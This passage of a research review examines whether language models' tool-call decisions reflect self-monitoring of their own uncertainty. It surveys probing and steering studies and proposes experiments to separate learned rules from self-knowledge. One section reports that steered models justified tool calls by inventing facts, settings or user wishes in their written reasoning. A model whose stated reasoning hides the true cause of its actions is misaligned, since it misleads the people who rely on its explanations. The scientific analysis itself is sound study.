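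The most recent of these studies helps explain what the signal consists of. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new topics, though part of the increase may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

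On questions similar to the training questions, the model's confidence estimates tracked its actual accuracy. On less familiar questions, they tracked how consistently it chose the same option, even when that option was wrong. Yax and colleagues call the first kind of signal third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the model's record on familiar topics in the same way. They call the second kind first-person, because it comes from the model's own state.

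This fits Ackerman's finding that entropy predicted models' choices better than correctness did. It also suggests that the signal could prompt tool use only when a model is uncertain. A model that assigns similar probabilities to several products for 4,837 × 926 could detect this and write code, but if it always made the same carrying error, it would have no uncertainty to detect and would confidently give the wrong answer.

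Even a first-person signal may not amount to self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must use information that is not available from the input, and it must represent its internal states as well as use them. They note that using internal states is not enough, since a model also does so when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Ackerman's controls address the first condition only imperfectly. None of the three main studies establishes the second, which matters for the stricter accounts of metacognition under the fourth premise.

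It is unclear how far these findings apply to current reasoning models. The newest models Ackerman tested date from August 2025, and developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies. Newer models did better in both of Ackerman's games, so the results may understate what the latest ones can do. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately excluded written reasoning. In Ackerman's study, models in thinking mode were mostly near certain of one answer by the time they responded, so there was little variation in entropy to compare with their choices. A model that reasons for several pages before it calls a tool may gain and lose confidence many times, and a single measurement before or after the reasoning would miss most of these changes.

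## What happens inside a model when it decides to call a tool

The abstention experiments involved no tools, but other researchers have looked inside models at the point where they either call a tool or start to answer. Some looked for information about the model's chance of failing without the tool, and others looked for what causes the model to call it. So far, there is little evidence that the information about failure drives the decision to call the tool.

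### Predicting failure before the model writes

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced a benchmark, When2Tool, with 15 kinds of single-step task, each in easy, medium and hard versions. Some involve calculation, from 20 + 20 up to products of twelve-digit numbers. Others involve knowledge, from the capital of France to the year of a fictional treaty. The rest involve following a procedure, from predicting the output of `print(2+3)` to predicting that of a program with dozens of steps.

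The six models in the study called tools too readily. With no instructions about when to use them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could do about 75 percent of easy tasks without tools. Asking the models to use tools less also removed calls they needed. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

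Yet a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt was good at predicting which tasks a model would fail without tools. Its AUC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B (guessing gives 0.5).

Part of the probe's success comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. The published accuracies imply that a score based only on the three difficulty levels would have an AUROC of roughly 0.78 for Qwen3-14B. The probe does much better, and it also separates failures from successes within each level, with AUROCs above 0.90.

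### What the question gives away

The kind of task in a question is a clue, as well as its difficulty level. The easy tasks include both naming the capital of France and giving the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character code that takes many steps to compute. A classifier that read only the question could recognise the kind of task and learn how often a given model fails at it. It could train on the same 900 tasks as the probe, with 20 examples of each kind at each level.

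The paper does not report how well such a classifier would do. Without that comparison, the AUROCs show that a model's failures are predictable, but not that the prediction depends on anything beyond what an outside observer could learn from the question and the model's past results. The paper acknowledges that its results do not establish that the probe is independent of "surface difficulty cues".

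A text-only classifier would miss some clues. For example, it could not tell from the name "the Accord of Velmorath" alone that there was no such treaty. But the name would be unfamiliar to any language model, so recognising it as unfamiliar would not be specific to one model.

In the first of three other tests that bear on the question, the researchers trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should use a tool. At a similar number of calls, accuracy was 84.8 percent with the probe trained on the model's own failures and 82.2 percent with the difficulty probe. The model's own results therefore seem to add information beyond task difficulty, although the difficulty probe also had a third fewer training examples and none of medium difficulty.

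In the second test, the researchers trained the probe on three of the five kinds of task in each group, and it still worked about as well. But they evaluated it on all five kinds, including the three it was trained on, so the result is hard to interpret.

The third test is the most informative. Without retraining, the probe for Qwen3-4B predicted failures on six sets of factual questions from other researchers, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80. These questions do not come in the benchmark's graded versions, so the probe must have picked up something more general than the task format. It could still be detecting how obscure or complicated a question is, which would apply to other models too.

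Improving a model's decisions about tools does not require access to its activations. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to predict the results of an agent's possible actions from only the text of the interaction. Letting this small model choose some of the actions improved the agent's average score.

### Information that the models do not fully use

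The activations of the When2Tool models already predict failure, yet the models call tools indiscriminately, possibly because this information has little influence on the call. The researchers decided which tasks got a tool using either the probe or Qwen3-4B's own probability of beginning its response with a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 percent with the probe and 85.6 percent with the model's own probability. So the model's probability of calling a tool reflected its need for one less well than its activations did.

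The researchers then used the probe to influence whether the models called tools. If the probe predicted success without a tool, they began the model's response with the sentence "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise they began it with a sentence about needing one. The model wrote the rest of the response and could still do the opposite. Qwen3-4B made 38 percent fewer tool calls, while its accuracy fell only from 89.2 to 88.5 percent. The sentences had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

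This improvement depended on an outside program that converted a signal into text, as with the software that indicated to ToRL-7B when to rely on its code. The result shows that the information was good enough to support better decisions, but not that the model would have used it without that help.

Fine-tuning did not connect the model's information about its failures to its tool calls either. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples in which it answered directly where it had succeeded without tools and called a tool where it had failed. It went from 0.94 calls per task to 0.95 with 900 examples and 1.00 with 6,000. Because this training used imitation of worked examples rather than reinforcement learning, the result is limited evidence of what ToRL's training could achieve. But it shows that a model can have information about its failures, and be trained on examples that fit that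 information, without becoming more selective about calling tools.

### How often calls match need

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* measured the mismatch between when models need a tool and when they call one. It tested four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. Each model answered every question ten times without tools. If all ten answers were correct, the researchers counted a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question. Otherwise, they counted it as necessary. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

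Between 26.5 and 54.0 percent of decisions on arithmetic did not match the model's need, and between 30.8 and 41.8 percent on TruthfulQA. The models erred in different directions on arithmetic:

| Model | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
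| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

A model with a high mismatch rate can still call a tool more often when it needs one. In the published counts, Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76 percent of the problems where it needed one and 45 percent of those where it did not. The figures were 30 and 15 percent for Qwen3-4B, and 26 and 14 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These three models were clearly more likely to call when they needed to, but they called too often or too rarely overall. Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to call when it needed the calculator (25 percent) than when it did not (31 percent).

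The strict definition of need also creates some of the mismatch. A model that solves a problem 93 percent of the time has only about an even chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so the tool is about as likely to count as necessary as not. Raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the share of arithmetic problems for which a tool counted as necessary from 26 to 35 percent on average. The definition also leaves out the resources a call uses and the model's success with the tool, which both affect whether a call is worthwhile. For example, an unneeded call to a reliable calculator wastes time but rarely causes a wrong answer.

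### Directions for need and for action

To find the source of the mismatch, the same researchers trained two probes on each model's activations, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other to predict whether it would call it. Each probe assigns a weight to each activation value, and these weights define a direction. Moving the activations along the first probe's direction raises the predicted need, and moving them along the second probe's direction raises the predicted chance of a call.

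Both probes often worked, though the one for need did much better on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA. The researchers' explanation is that an arithmetic expression shows how hard the problem is, whereas the wording of a factual question reveals little about its difficulty. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for self-monitoring, because the probe may only be detecting difficulty that is visible in the question.

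The researchers compared the two directions with cosine similarity. For the need direction *n* and the action direction *a*, this is

cosine similarity = (*n* · *a*) / (|*n*| |*a*|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the two Qwen models, the directions for arithmetic were partly aligned in some of the middle layers. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, they were almost perpendicular in all four models. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity at that point was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

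The researchers use this to explain why the need for a tool does not translate into calls. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 8,192 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-70B, their similarity is typically around 0.01 in size. The measured values therefore show that the directions are not aligned, as one would expect by default.

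Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. Suppose a model has only two activations, the first indicating need for a tool and the second a coming call. The directions for need and calls are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If a hard problem produces the activations (0.9, 0.8) and an easy one produces (0.2, 0.1), need and calls still rise together. Need could have influenced the decision in the middle layers, where the Qwen models' directions were partly aligned, without leaving any alignment at the end.

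### The knowing-doing gap

The researchers' second argument does not depend on geometry. They treated the probe's prediction of need as the model's internal "cognition" and, for each question, compared it with whether the model actually needed a tool and whether it called one. In most cases where the action did not match the need, the probe's prediction was correct but the model acted against it. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". Many mismatches occurred even when the probe's prediction was nearly certain, so the gap was not limited to borderline cases.

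The word "knowing" assumes that the model uses what the probe detects as a judgement. But the probe learned to predict need from the results of the ten runs, so it may be accurate even if the model doesn't use the same information. Whenever a predictor is more accurate than the model's calls, most mismatches will be cases where the predictor was right and the call was wrong. A rule based on the length of the numbers would produce the same gap if it were as accurate as the probe, but that wouldn't make the rule part of the model's knowledge.

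In a further experiment, the researchers used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted that one was needed and blocking calls otherwise. On arithmetic problems that were not in the probe's training data, the mismatch fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

The result for Qwen3-8B is less impressive than it looks, because the model needed the calculator on only about 14 percent of problems. Blocking every call would have reduced its mismatch to about 14 percent without any probe. Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator on about 41 percent of problems, and blocking every call would have made its decisions slightly worse, so the probe did contribute to that model's improvement.

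The researchers also steered the models along the action direction, only in cases where the original decision had been wrong. This corrected between 94.5 and 100 percent of the decisions on arithmetic and between 66.2 and 99.1 percent on TruthfulQA, so the action direction influences calls. They did not steer along the need direction, because no output directly shows what a model "believes" about its need, and they describe their evidence about need as correlational. However, steering along the need direction could still have shown whether it affects calls, since calls are observable.

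When the researchers asked the models to say yes or no, before answering, to whether they needed a tool, the replies were only weakly related to actual need. Llama-3.1-8B said it did not need a tool for any TruthfulQA question. Most models then acted on their written reply, which changed Qwen3-8B's decision on 49 percent of arithmetic problems. A written judgement can therefore have a large effect on tool use even when it is a poor one.

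### One verb can flip the decision

Although need has no proven effect on tool calls, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that a single word in a request can determine whether a model makes one. They gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a tool for writing files. The model called the tool when asked to "write" or "save" a function, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" or "explore" the same function. They collected 500 such pairs of requests for each model they studied, keeping only pairs in which the verb changed the decision.

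To locate the decision, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from a run with "write" into the matching run with "discuss". Doing this at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call in every case. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of run over 300 pairs to get a single direction, the "tool-call vector". On 200 other pairs, adding this vector to the "discuss" runs always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" runs always prevented one.

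One might expect "write" to create an urge to call the tool. Gong and colleagues found instead that most of the urge was already there. The system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's request) contained a general role description, a description of the tool and instructions on how to format a call. Removing parts of it changed how likely the model was to begin with a call:

| System prompt | Neutral verb, such as "handle" | Analysis verb, such as "discuss" |
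|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool description | 95% | 41% |
| Without the format instructions | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Format instructions only | 100% | 99.5% |

The format instructions alone made the model almost certain to call a tool, whatever the request. The tool description made the model sensitive to the request's wording. With the complete prompt, an analysis verb in the request reduced the model's tendency to call a tool to almost zero.

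Gong and colleagues traced this reduction to components in layers 20 to 23 that were more active for analysis verbs and pushed against the tool-call vector. When they switched off the five most suppressive of about 655,000 components, the model called the tool on 25.5 percent of analysis requests, up from zero. Those five account for only part of the suppression, so the rest must be spread more widely.

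Suppression of this kind can depend on wording because it need not involve the model's ability. Within each pair, the function and the model's chance of writing it correctly were the same, yet the decision flipped. The tool only saves text to a file, so it would not have helped the model write the function. The model had to work out what the user wanted done, rather than whether it could do a calculation unaided.

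The verb's effect, however, depended on how it related to the available tool. When asked to "review" a function, the model made a call on 4 percent of requests if it had the file-writing tool and on 100 percent if it had a tool for submitting reviews. This is sensible behaviour, and the model needs no information about itself to produce it.

### The same direction in other settings

Gong and colleagues tested whether a direction found with coding verbs also works for web searches, database queries and emails, using new tools and new verbs. After they adjusted the direction's length for each domain, adding it always produced a call in Qwen3-8B, and subtracting it always prevented one. A random direction of the same length changed nothing.

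The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting the direction prevented 36.7 percent of calls and adding it produced a call in 70 percent of the turns where the model would have written text. On requests without any instruction to act, such as questions that only imply that something should be looked up, subtracting the direction prevented 93.1 percent of calls.

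Gong and colleagues found similar directions in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, though IBM's Granite-3.3-8B was harder to control. On requests without an instruction to act, subtracting the direction at normal strength prevented only 35.5 percent of that model's tool calls.

These tests suggest that many different routes to a tool call pass through the same late stage. They do not show what triggers that stage in each case, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that transfer does not establish "identical formation mechanisms" for different kinds of request. A signal about the model's chance of failing could be one influence, but they did not test for it.

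The findings are also relevant to response competition, whose simplest models assume a constant tendency to decline. In Qwen3-8B, the tendency to call a tool clearly varies with the request. Qwen3-8B therefore has a mechanism that could in principle raise this tendency on problems it is likely to get wrong. So far, the evidence shows that the mechanism responds to the instructions, the wording and the available tool.

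### Deciding before reasoning begins

That experiment switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so the model had to decide with its first token. Written reasoning would give a model a chance to notice that it is struggling. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the decision is already present before this reasoning starts.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would eventually call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered towards the end. The initial prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

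A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. If someone asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, an observer can predict that a sensible model will not call it, even if the model needs several sentences to reach that conclusion. One of the two benchmarks consists largely of questions like this, where the right action depends on whether a suitable tool exists and whether the user has supplied the necessary details. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report how well the text alone predicts the decisions.

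Their steering experiments provide stronger evidence. They steered the models along the average difference between activations that preceded a call and activations that did not. At the strongest settings, steering towards a call changed 21 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and steering away changed 11 to 58 percent. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not change any decisions.

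The models' written reasoning often adapted to the change. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark". Without steering, the model wrote that it could only set the volume and explained that it could not play music. With steering, it again wrote that it could only set the volume, but then concluded that the right action was to set it to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how steering changed the reasoning. On one benchmark, the two judges gave the same classification in 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had mainly justified the call by inventing facts, settings or wishes of the user. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often became long and hesitant. A model's written reasoning can therefore justify a tool call that had another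 cause, just as people can misidentify why they declined a difficult test.

However, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model reasoned and answered. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began reasoning. On the same benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a call changed 62 percent of decisions with reasoning and 29 percent without, perhaps because steering applied throughout the longer text had more opportunities to take effect.

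### A decision that forms during reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a different pattern in a related choice. They had Qwen3-8B follow a conversation between several people and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was appropriate about 13 percent of the time, for example when someone got a fact wrong.

Unlike the studies of tool calls, this study compared the probe with a classifier that used only the text. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text-only classifier. The margins of error overlap, so the activations gave little sign of a decision beyond what could be predicted from the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

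The late figure is less informative than the early one because the model has by then written out its reasons, and a probe may only be picking up what the text already makes obvious. Mendi and Bent therefore also tested whether the reasoning affects the decision. In one condition they cut the reasoning off halfway, and in another they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. Compared with filler, half of the real reasoning kept the model's decisions closer to those it made with the full reasoning. The effect was modest but statistically reliable, which suggests that the content of the reasoning contributes to the decision.

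Mendi and Bent also trained another version of the same model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. The weak result for the reasoning version is therefore unlikely to mean that such probes cannot detect decisions about when to speak.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Whether a listed tool fits a request is often clear from the prompt, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation requires working out what the speakers have missed. Using code in mathematics could resemble either task. A request to multiply two twelve-digit numbers obviously calls for a calculator, but in a competition problem the awkward calculation may appear only after a page of reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt would then be too early to detect any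 effect of that calculation on the model.

### Readable, used and about the model

Probes for tool need found information inside the model about which problems it would fail, but no experiment showed that this information causes tool calls. The tool-call vector does cause them, but the experiments link it to instructions, wording and the available tools.

The hardest part is deciding whether a signal is about the model or only about the problem. In the study of mismatches, Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator on 52 percent of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-8B on 14 percent of the same problems. Probes for the two models would have to separate the problems differently, but they could do so by using different cut-offs for the length of the expression. Training a probe on one model's labels therefore does not ensure that the signal is specific to that model. Ashuach and colleagues found that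 another model's activations predicted success in mathematics equally well, so a signal that is only about the problem is a serious possibility.

A signal about the model itself should differ between two problems that look equally hard but that the model handles differently. It should also change if training improves the model's arithmetic while the problems stay the same. To support the third premise, the same signal would also have to influence the decision to call a tool. None of these studies has shown that a single signal meets all three conditions, and none examined the models that Li and colleagues trained.

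## Experiments that could separate self-monitoring from learned rules

A learned rule and self-monitoring can lead to the same tool calls on familiar problems. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something that only one of them depends on. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Test | A learned rule predicts | Self-monitoring predicts | Run on tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: change the number of calls allowed after training | The model writes about as many programs as before | Extra calls go to problems where the model is still likely to fail | Only related experiments |
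| Crossover: find similar-looking problems on which two models fail on opposite halves | Both models call on the same problems | Each model calls more on the half it fails | No |
| Skill: improve one narrow skill with no tools present | Calls on that skill stay the same until new tool training | Calls on that skill fall at once | No |
| Tool: change the tool or its description | Calls stay the same, or change equally on all problems | Calls to a worse tool fall most where the model can manage alone | Yes, but rarely problem by problem |
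| Steering: change an internal confidence signal while the question stays fixed | Calls stay the same | Lower confidence leads to more calls | Only with inserted text |

### Changing the cap

Li and colleagues trained most of their models with a cap of one executed call per response. Researchers could raise the cap to four after training. A model with a habit of writing one program would still write one, while a self-monitoring model should sometimes write a second, mainly when the first has not made a correct answer likely.

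A negative result would be weak evidence, however. Under a cap of one, a second program was always useless, so training may have removed second programs even from a model that still detects its own uncertainty. Researchers could avoid this problem by training with a cap of four and then allowing only one call. A self-monitoring model should save that call for the step it is most likely to get wrong. But the prompt would have to state the new limit, so the result would also depend on how well the model follows instructions.

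No experiment so far quite does this. *Agent RL Scaling Law* varied the cap between training runs, and Hu and colleagues used a cap of eight calls in both training and testing. *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of combinatorial problems, used recorded runs of up to eight rounds of tool use to calculate what each model would have scored if the run had stopped earlier. Llama-3.3-70B reached its full accuracy within two rounds, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained much of its accuracy only after four. The models produced these runs under the original limit, so the calculation cannot show whether they would have adapted to a lower one. *MathConstraint* notes that a model told the limit in advance might skip exploratory calls and do better.

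*To Call or Not to Call* varied the stated price of a call from $0 to $10,000, with a total budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. At $20 per call, the model can afford one call for every question, and at $200 only one for every ten. In one version of the prompt, the model has to work out how many calls it has left. Pricing calls this way tests whether a model rations them, and which questions it uses them on would show how well. But a rule that ranks questions by how hard they look could also ration calls well.

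### Two models that fail on opposite problems

If calls depend only on surface cues, two models with the same rule should call on the same problems, even if one calls more often. Suppose researchers run two models many times without code on a large pool of multiplications. They pick 200 with the same wording and the same number of digits. Model A usually fails on 100 of these and solves the other 100, and Model B does the reverse. The researchers then provide an interpreter and count calls. The table shows two possible results, with invented figures:

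| | Calls on the 100 problems A fails | Calls on the 100 problems B fails |
|---|---|---|
| *Calls cross over* | | |
| Model A | 80 | 30 |
| Model B | 25 | 75 |
| *Calls do not cross over* | | |
| Model A | 70 | 68 |
| Model B | 35 | 37 |

When calls cross over, each model calls the tool far more often on the problems it fails, and each makes the right choice on 150 of the 200 problems. When they do not, A calls the tool almost twice as often as B, but each model chooses correctly on only 102 problems, about as many as by chance. Their overall call rates could differ because the models share a single scale of difficulty but have different cut-offs.

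The size of the crossover is one model's difference between the two halves minus the other model's difference. That is (80 − 30) − (25 − 75) = 100 points in the first case and (70 − 68) − (35 − 37) = 4 points in the second.

If the researchers chose problems based on only a few runs, some problems would count as failures by bad luck, which would make a real crossover look smaller. They should therefore check both models' success rates again with fresh runs.

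Nobody appears to have published this test for tool calls, but much of the data it needs exists. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* measured four models' need for a calculator on the same 4,000 problems. The problems came from 13 families, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one (504 × 61), and the models often failed on different problems. A researcher could look within one family for pairs of problems where one model fails only the first and another fails only the second. The paper compares each model's calls only with that model's own need.

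Moran and Whiting ran a similar comparison on what models say about their abilities and found almost no crossover. Tool calls might still reflect information that those statements don't include.

### Why a crossover would not be enough

A crossover would rule out a single rule shared by both models, but each model could have learned its own. Suppose A tends to make mistakes on numbers containing a 7, and B on numbers containing a 0. Outcome reward would favour using code on those numbers in each model. Their calls would then cross over without either model detecting its own uncertainty as it works.

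Researchers could match the problems for sevens and zeros too, but that would remove only the cues they had thought of. Because a model's weights stay the same from one problem to the next, the difference between the problems it solves and those it fails must lie in their text, apart from random variation between runs. Training could in principle teach the model a rule based on that difference, however complicated it is.

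Models can learn something about themselves from such a record of results. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that a model predicted its own accuracy better after training on its own past accuracy than after training on another model's. The advantage was small, which suggests that the models share most of their weaknesses, but even a small advantage could produce some crossover without self-monitoring.

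### Changing what the model can do

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's ability after tool training ends, because no reward has yet linked the new ability to tool calls. Suppose a model that has finished tool training can solve 30 percent of multiplications containing a 7 without code, and calls the interpreter on 80 percent of such problems. Researchers then train it on these multiplications, with no interpreter and no mention of one, until it solves 95 percent. They give the interpreter back and count calls before any further tool training.

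A learned rule of writing code for sevens should survive the new training, which neither rewarded nor penalised tool calls. A signal that tracks the model's current chances of success should change with them. The problems are the same as before, so their wording cannot explain a change in tool calls.

The most obvious confound is that practice without tools may make the model less likely to call them on any task. Researchers would therefore also measure calls on an untrained skill, such as finding remainders. If the call rate fell from 80 to 35 percent on the multiplications and from 78 to 70 percent on remainders, 37 points of the 45-point drop would be specific to the trained skill.

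Those 37 points could still reflect a new rule. The model has now seen many multiplications with a 7, each followed by an answer in text, and may have learned to answer such problems in text. To check, researchers could train another copy on the same problems with wrong answers, varied so that it does not learn one consistent mistake. A learned rule would make this copy call the tool less often, like the first one, whereas self-monitoring should make it call the tool more often because it has become worse at the task.

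Response competition could remain a confound even with this control. A model that improves at multiplication gives its best text answer a higher probability, and that increase alone may lead it to answer in text instead of writing code. Researchers would have to check whether the probability of the code marker itself had changed. They could also make the model choose between code and text before it can give an answer, much as Ackerman did with delegation.

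If calls did not change, the model might still have some knowledge of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the mechanism that registered whether a model knew about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the one that retrieved the facts. Such a mechanism could go out of date when training changes what the model can do. The model would then have some self-knowledge, but its calls would not depend on its present state.

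### Precedents from self-prediction

Nobody appears to have run the skill test on tool calls, but researchers have altered a model and then tested its predictions about itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models on the first model's real responses, to see whether those models could predict its behaviour equally well. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time.

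Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. This before-and-after comparison is the better template for the skill test because the predictions changed with the behaviour. Neither figure is high, though, and the method failed on more complex tasks.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can only because the two models differ, for example in their training data. This objection applies to comparisons between Llama and GPT-4o, but much less to comparisons of a model's predictions with its own behaviour before and after a change.

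*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) later found that self-prediction does not always need special training. It tested models on tasks such as predicting the fourth word of a response without writing it or reasoning first. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how the skill test could go wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to start its responses to 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at predicting those words, although it had never trained on questions about its own responses. They suggest that the model learned to associate each prompt with a word and gave that word as its prediction. In the skill test, the model could similarly learn to associate a kind of problem with answering in text, which is why the copy trained on wrong answers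 matters.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. On one set of questions, self-prediction improved after training, but so did a prediction based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the trained model had become more typical. Only improvement beyond that of the average-based prediction is evidence of self-knowledge, and the paper found no consistent gain on questions about models' capabilities. Anyone running the skill test should therefore measure the model's unaided success again after training, since more than the intended skill may have changed.

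A model might also predict its own response by simulating it internally, as Binder and colleagues and later Singh and colleagues point out. In the skill test, a model might work out part of the multiplication before its first token and call the interpreter if no clear answer emerged. The call would then depend on the model's own state, which is enough for the third premise, but it would not show that the model represents that state as its own.

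### Controlling for bias and familiarity

A self-assessment test also has to rule out ways of doing well without self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results 90.7 percent of the time. But it answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, so its replies would have matched more often if it had always said yes.

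Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from research on human perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0, however often the model outputs "yes". Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, which is modest given that Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate.

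They then trained small models to assess themselves better. The training repeatedly made random changes to a model's weights and moved the weights towards the changes that scored best. A correct answer with a "yes" earned 2 points and a wrong answer with a "yes" earned 0. Any answer with a "no" earned 1 point, so a model could not gain by getting questions wrong on purpose and then answering "no". In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

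Such a model might only have learned to say yes to the kind of question people often discuss. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1.5 to 51.6 percent. After they trained it to assess itself on ordinary trivia, its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. A model would score about 0.65 if, for example, it said yes to 63 percent of the questions it got right and 37 percent of those it got wrong.

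The invented events rule out familiarity from earlier training, but not familiarity from the experiment itself. The model had trained on half of the questions and answered about half correctly. If these were largely the same questions, it could have done well just by recognising the ones it had seen. Recognition would still be a signal about the model's own state, since a question's wording doesn't show whether the model has seen it before. But it would indicate past exposure to the question rather than the ability to produce the answer.

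Park and colleagues also tested whether the improvement depended on the question's format. They put the question and the self-assessment into a single prompt that let the model reply "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model had never trained on this format, but its choice between answering and saying "I don't know" matched its actual results 78.1 percent of the time, up from 59.9 percent.

The same controls would be useful for tool calls. Researchers could train a model to use a search engine, teach it invented facts while search is unavailable, and then see whether it stops searching for those facts. Park and colleagues leave tool use to future work, but they suggest that a model with tools would also have to assess what it can accomplish.

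### Changing the tool

Researchers have run versions of the tool test more often than the others. The experiments with corrupted calculators, for example, found that models often adopt wrong results. Gong and colleagues found that models' tool calls changed when the tool descriptions were changed.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) made a search tool fail while agents were using it. The agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, and during a failure the software returned a paragraph from another question's collection. After each result, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result had been useful. The agents rarely stopped searching when the model judged a result useless. Continuing to search could be reasonable if the agent didn't know its budget, so the researchers also tested prompts that stated it.

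An agent that stops calling a faulty tool has learned something about the tool, but not necessarily about itself. The evidence for self-monitoring would be which calls it stops making. Suppose an interpreter starts returning wrong results half the time, and the model never notices which ones are wrong. Calling it would still help on problems the model solves 30 percent of the time alone, but would hurt on those it solves 70 percent of the time. A self-monitoring model that had learned of the fault should keep calling the interpreter on the harder problems and stop on the easier ones. A model following a learned rule to avoid a tool after several bad results would call it less on both.

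Even this pattern could come from a rule about which problems look hard. Combining the tool test with the crossover or skill test would be more informative. The experiments with faulty tools mainly measured whether models accepted wrong results, not which calls they stopped making.

### Changing the model's confidence

The steering test keeps the question the same, so a rule about the question cannot explain a change in tool calls. The difficulty is finding a steering direction that changes the model's confidence rather than just its tendency to call tools. Kumaran and colleagues had this problem with abstention.

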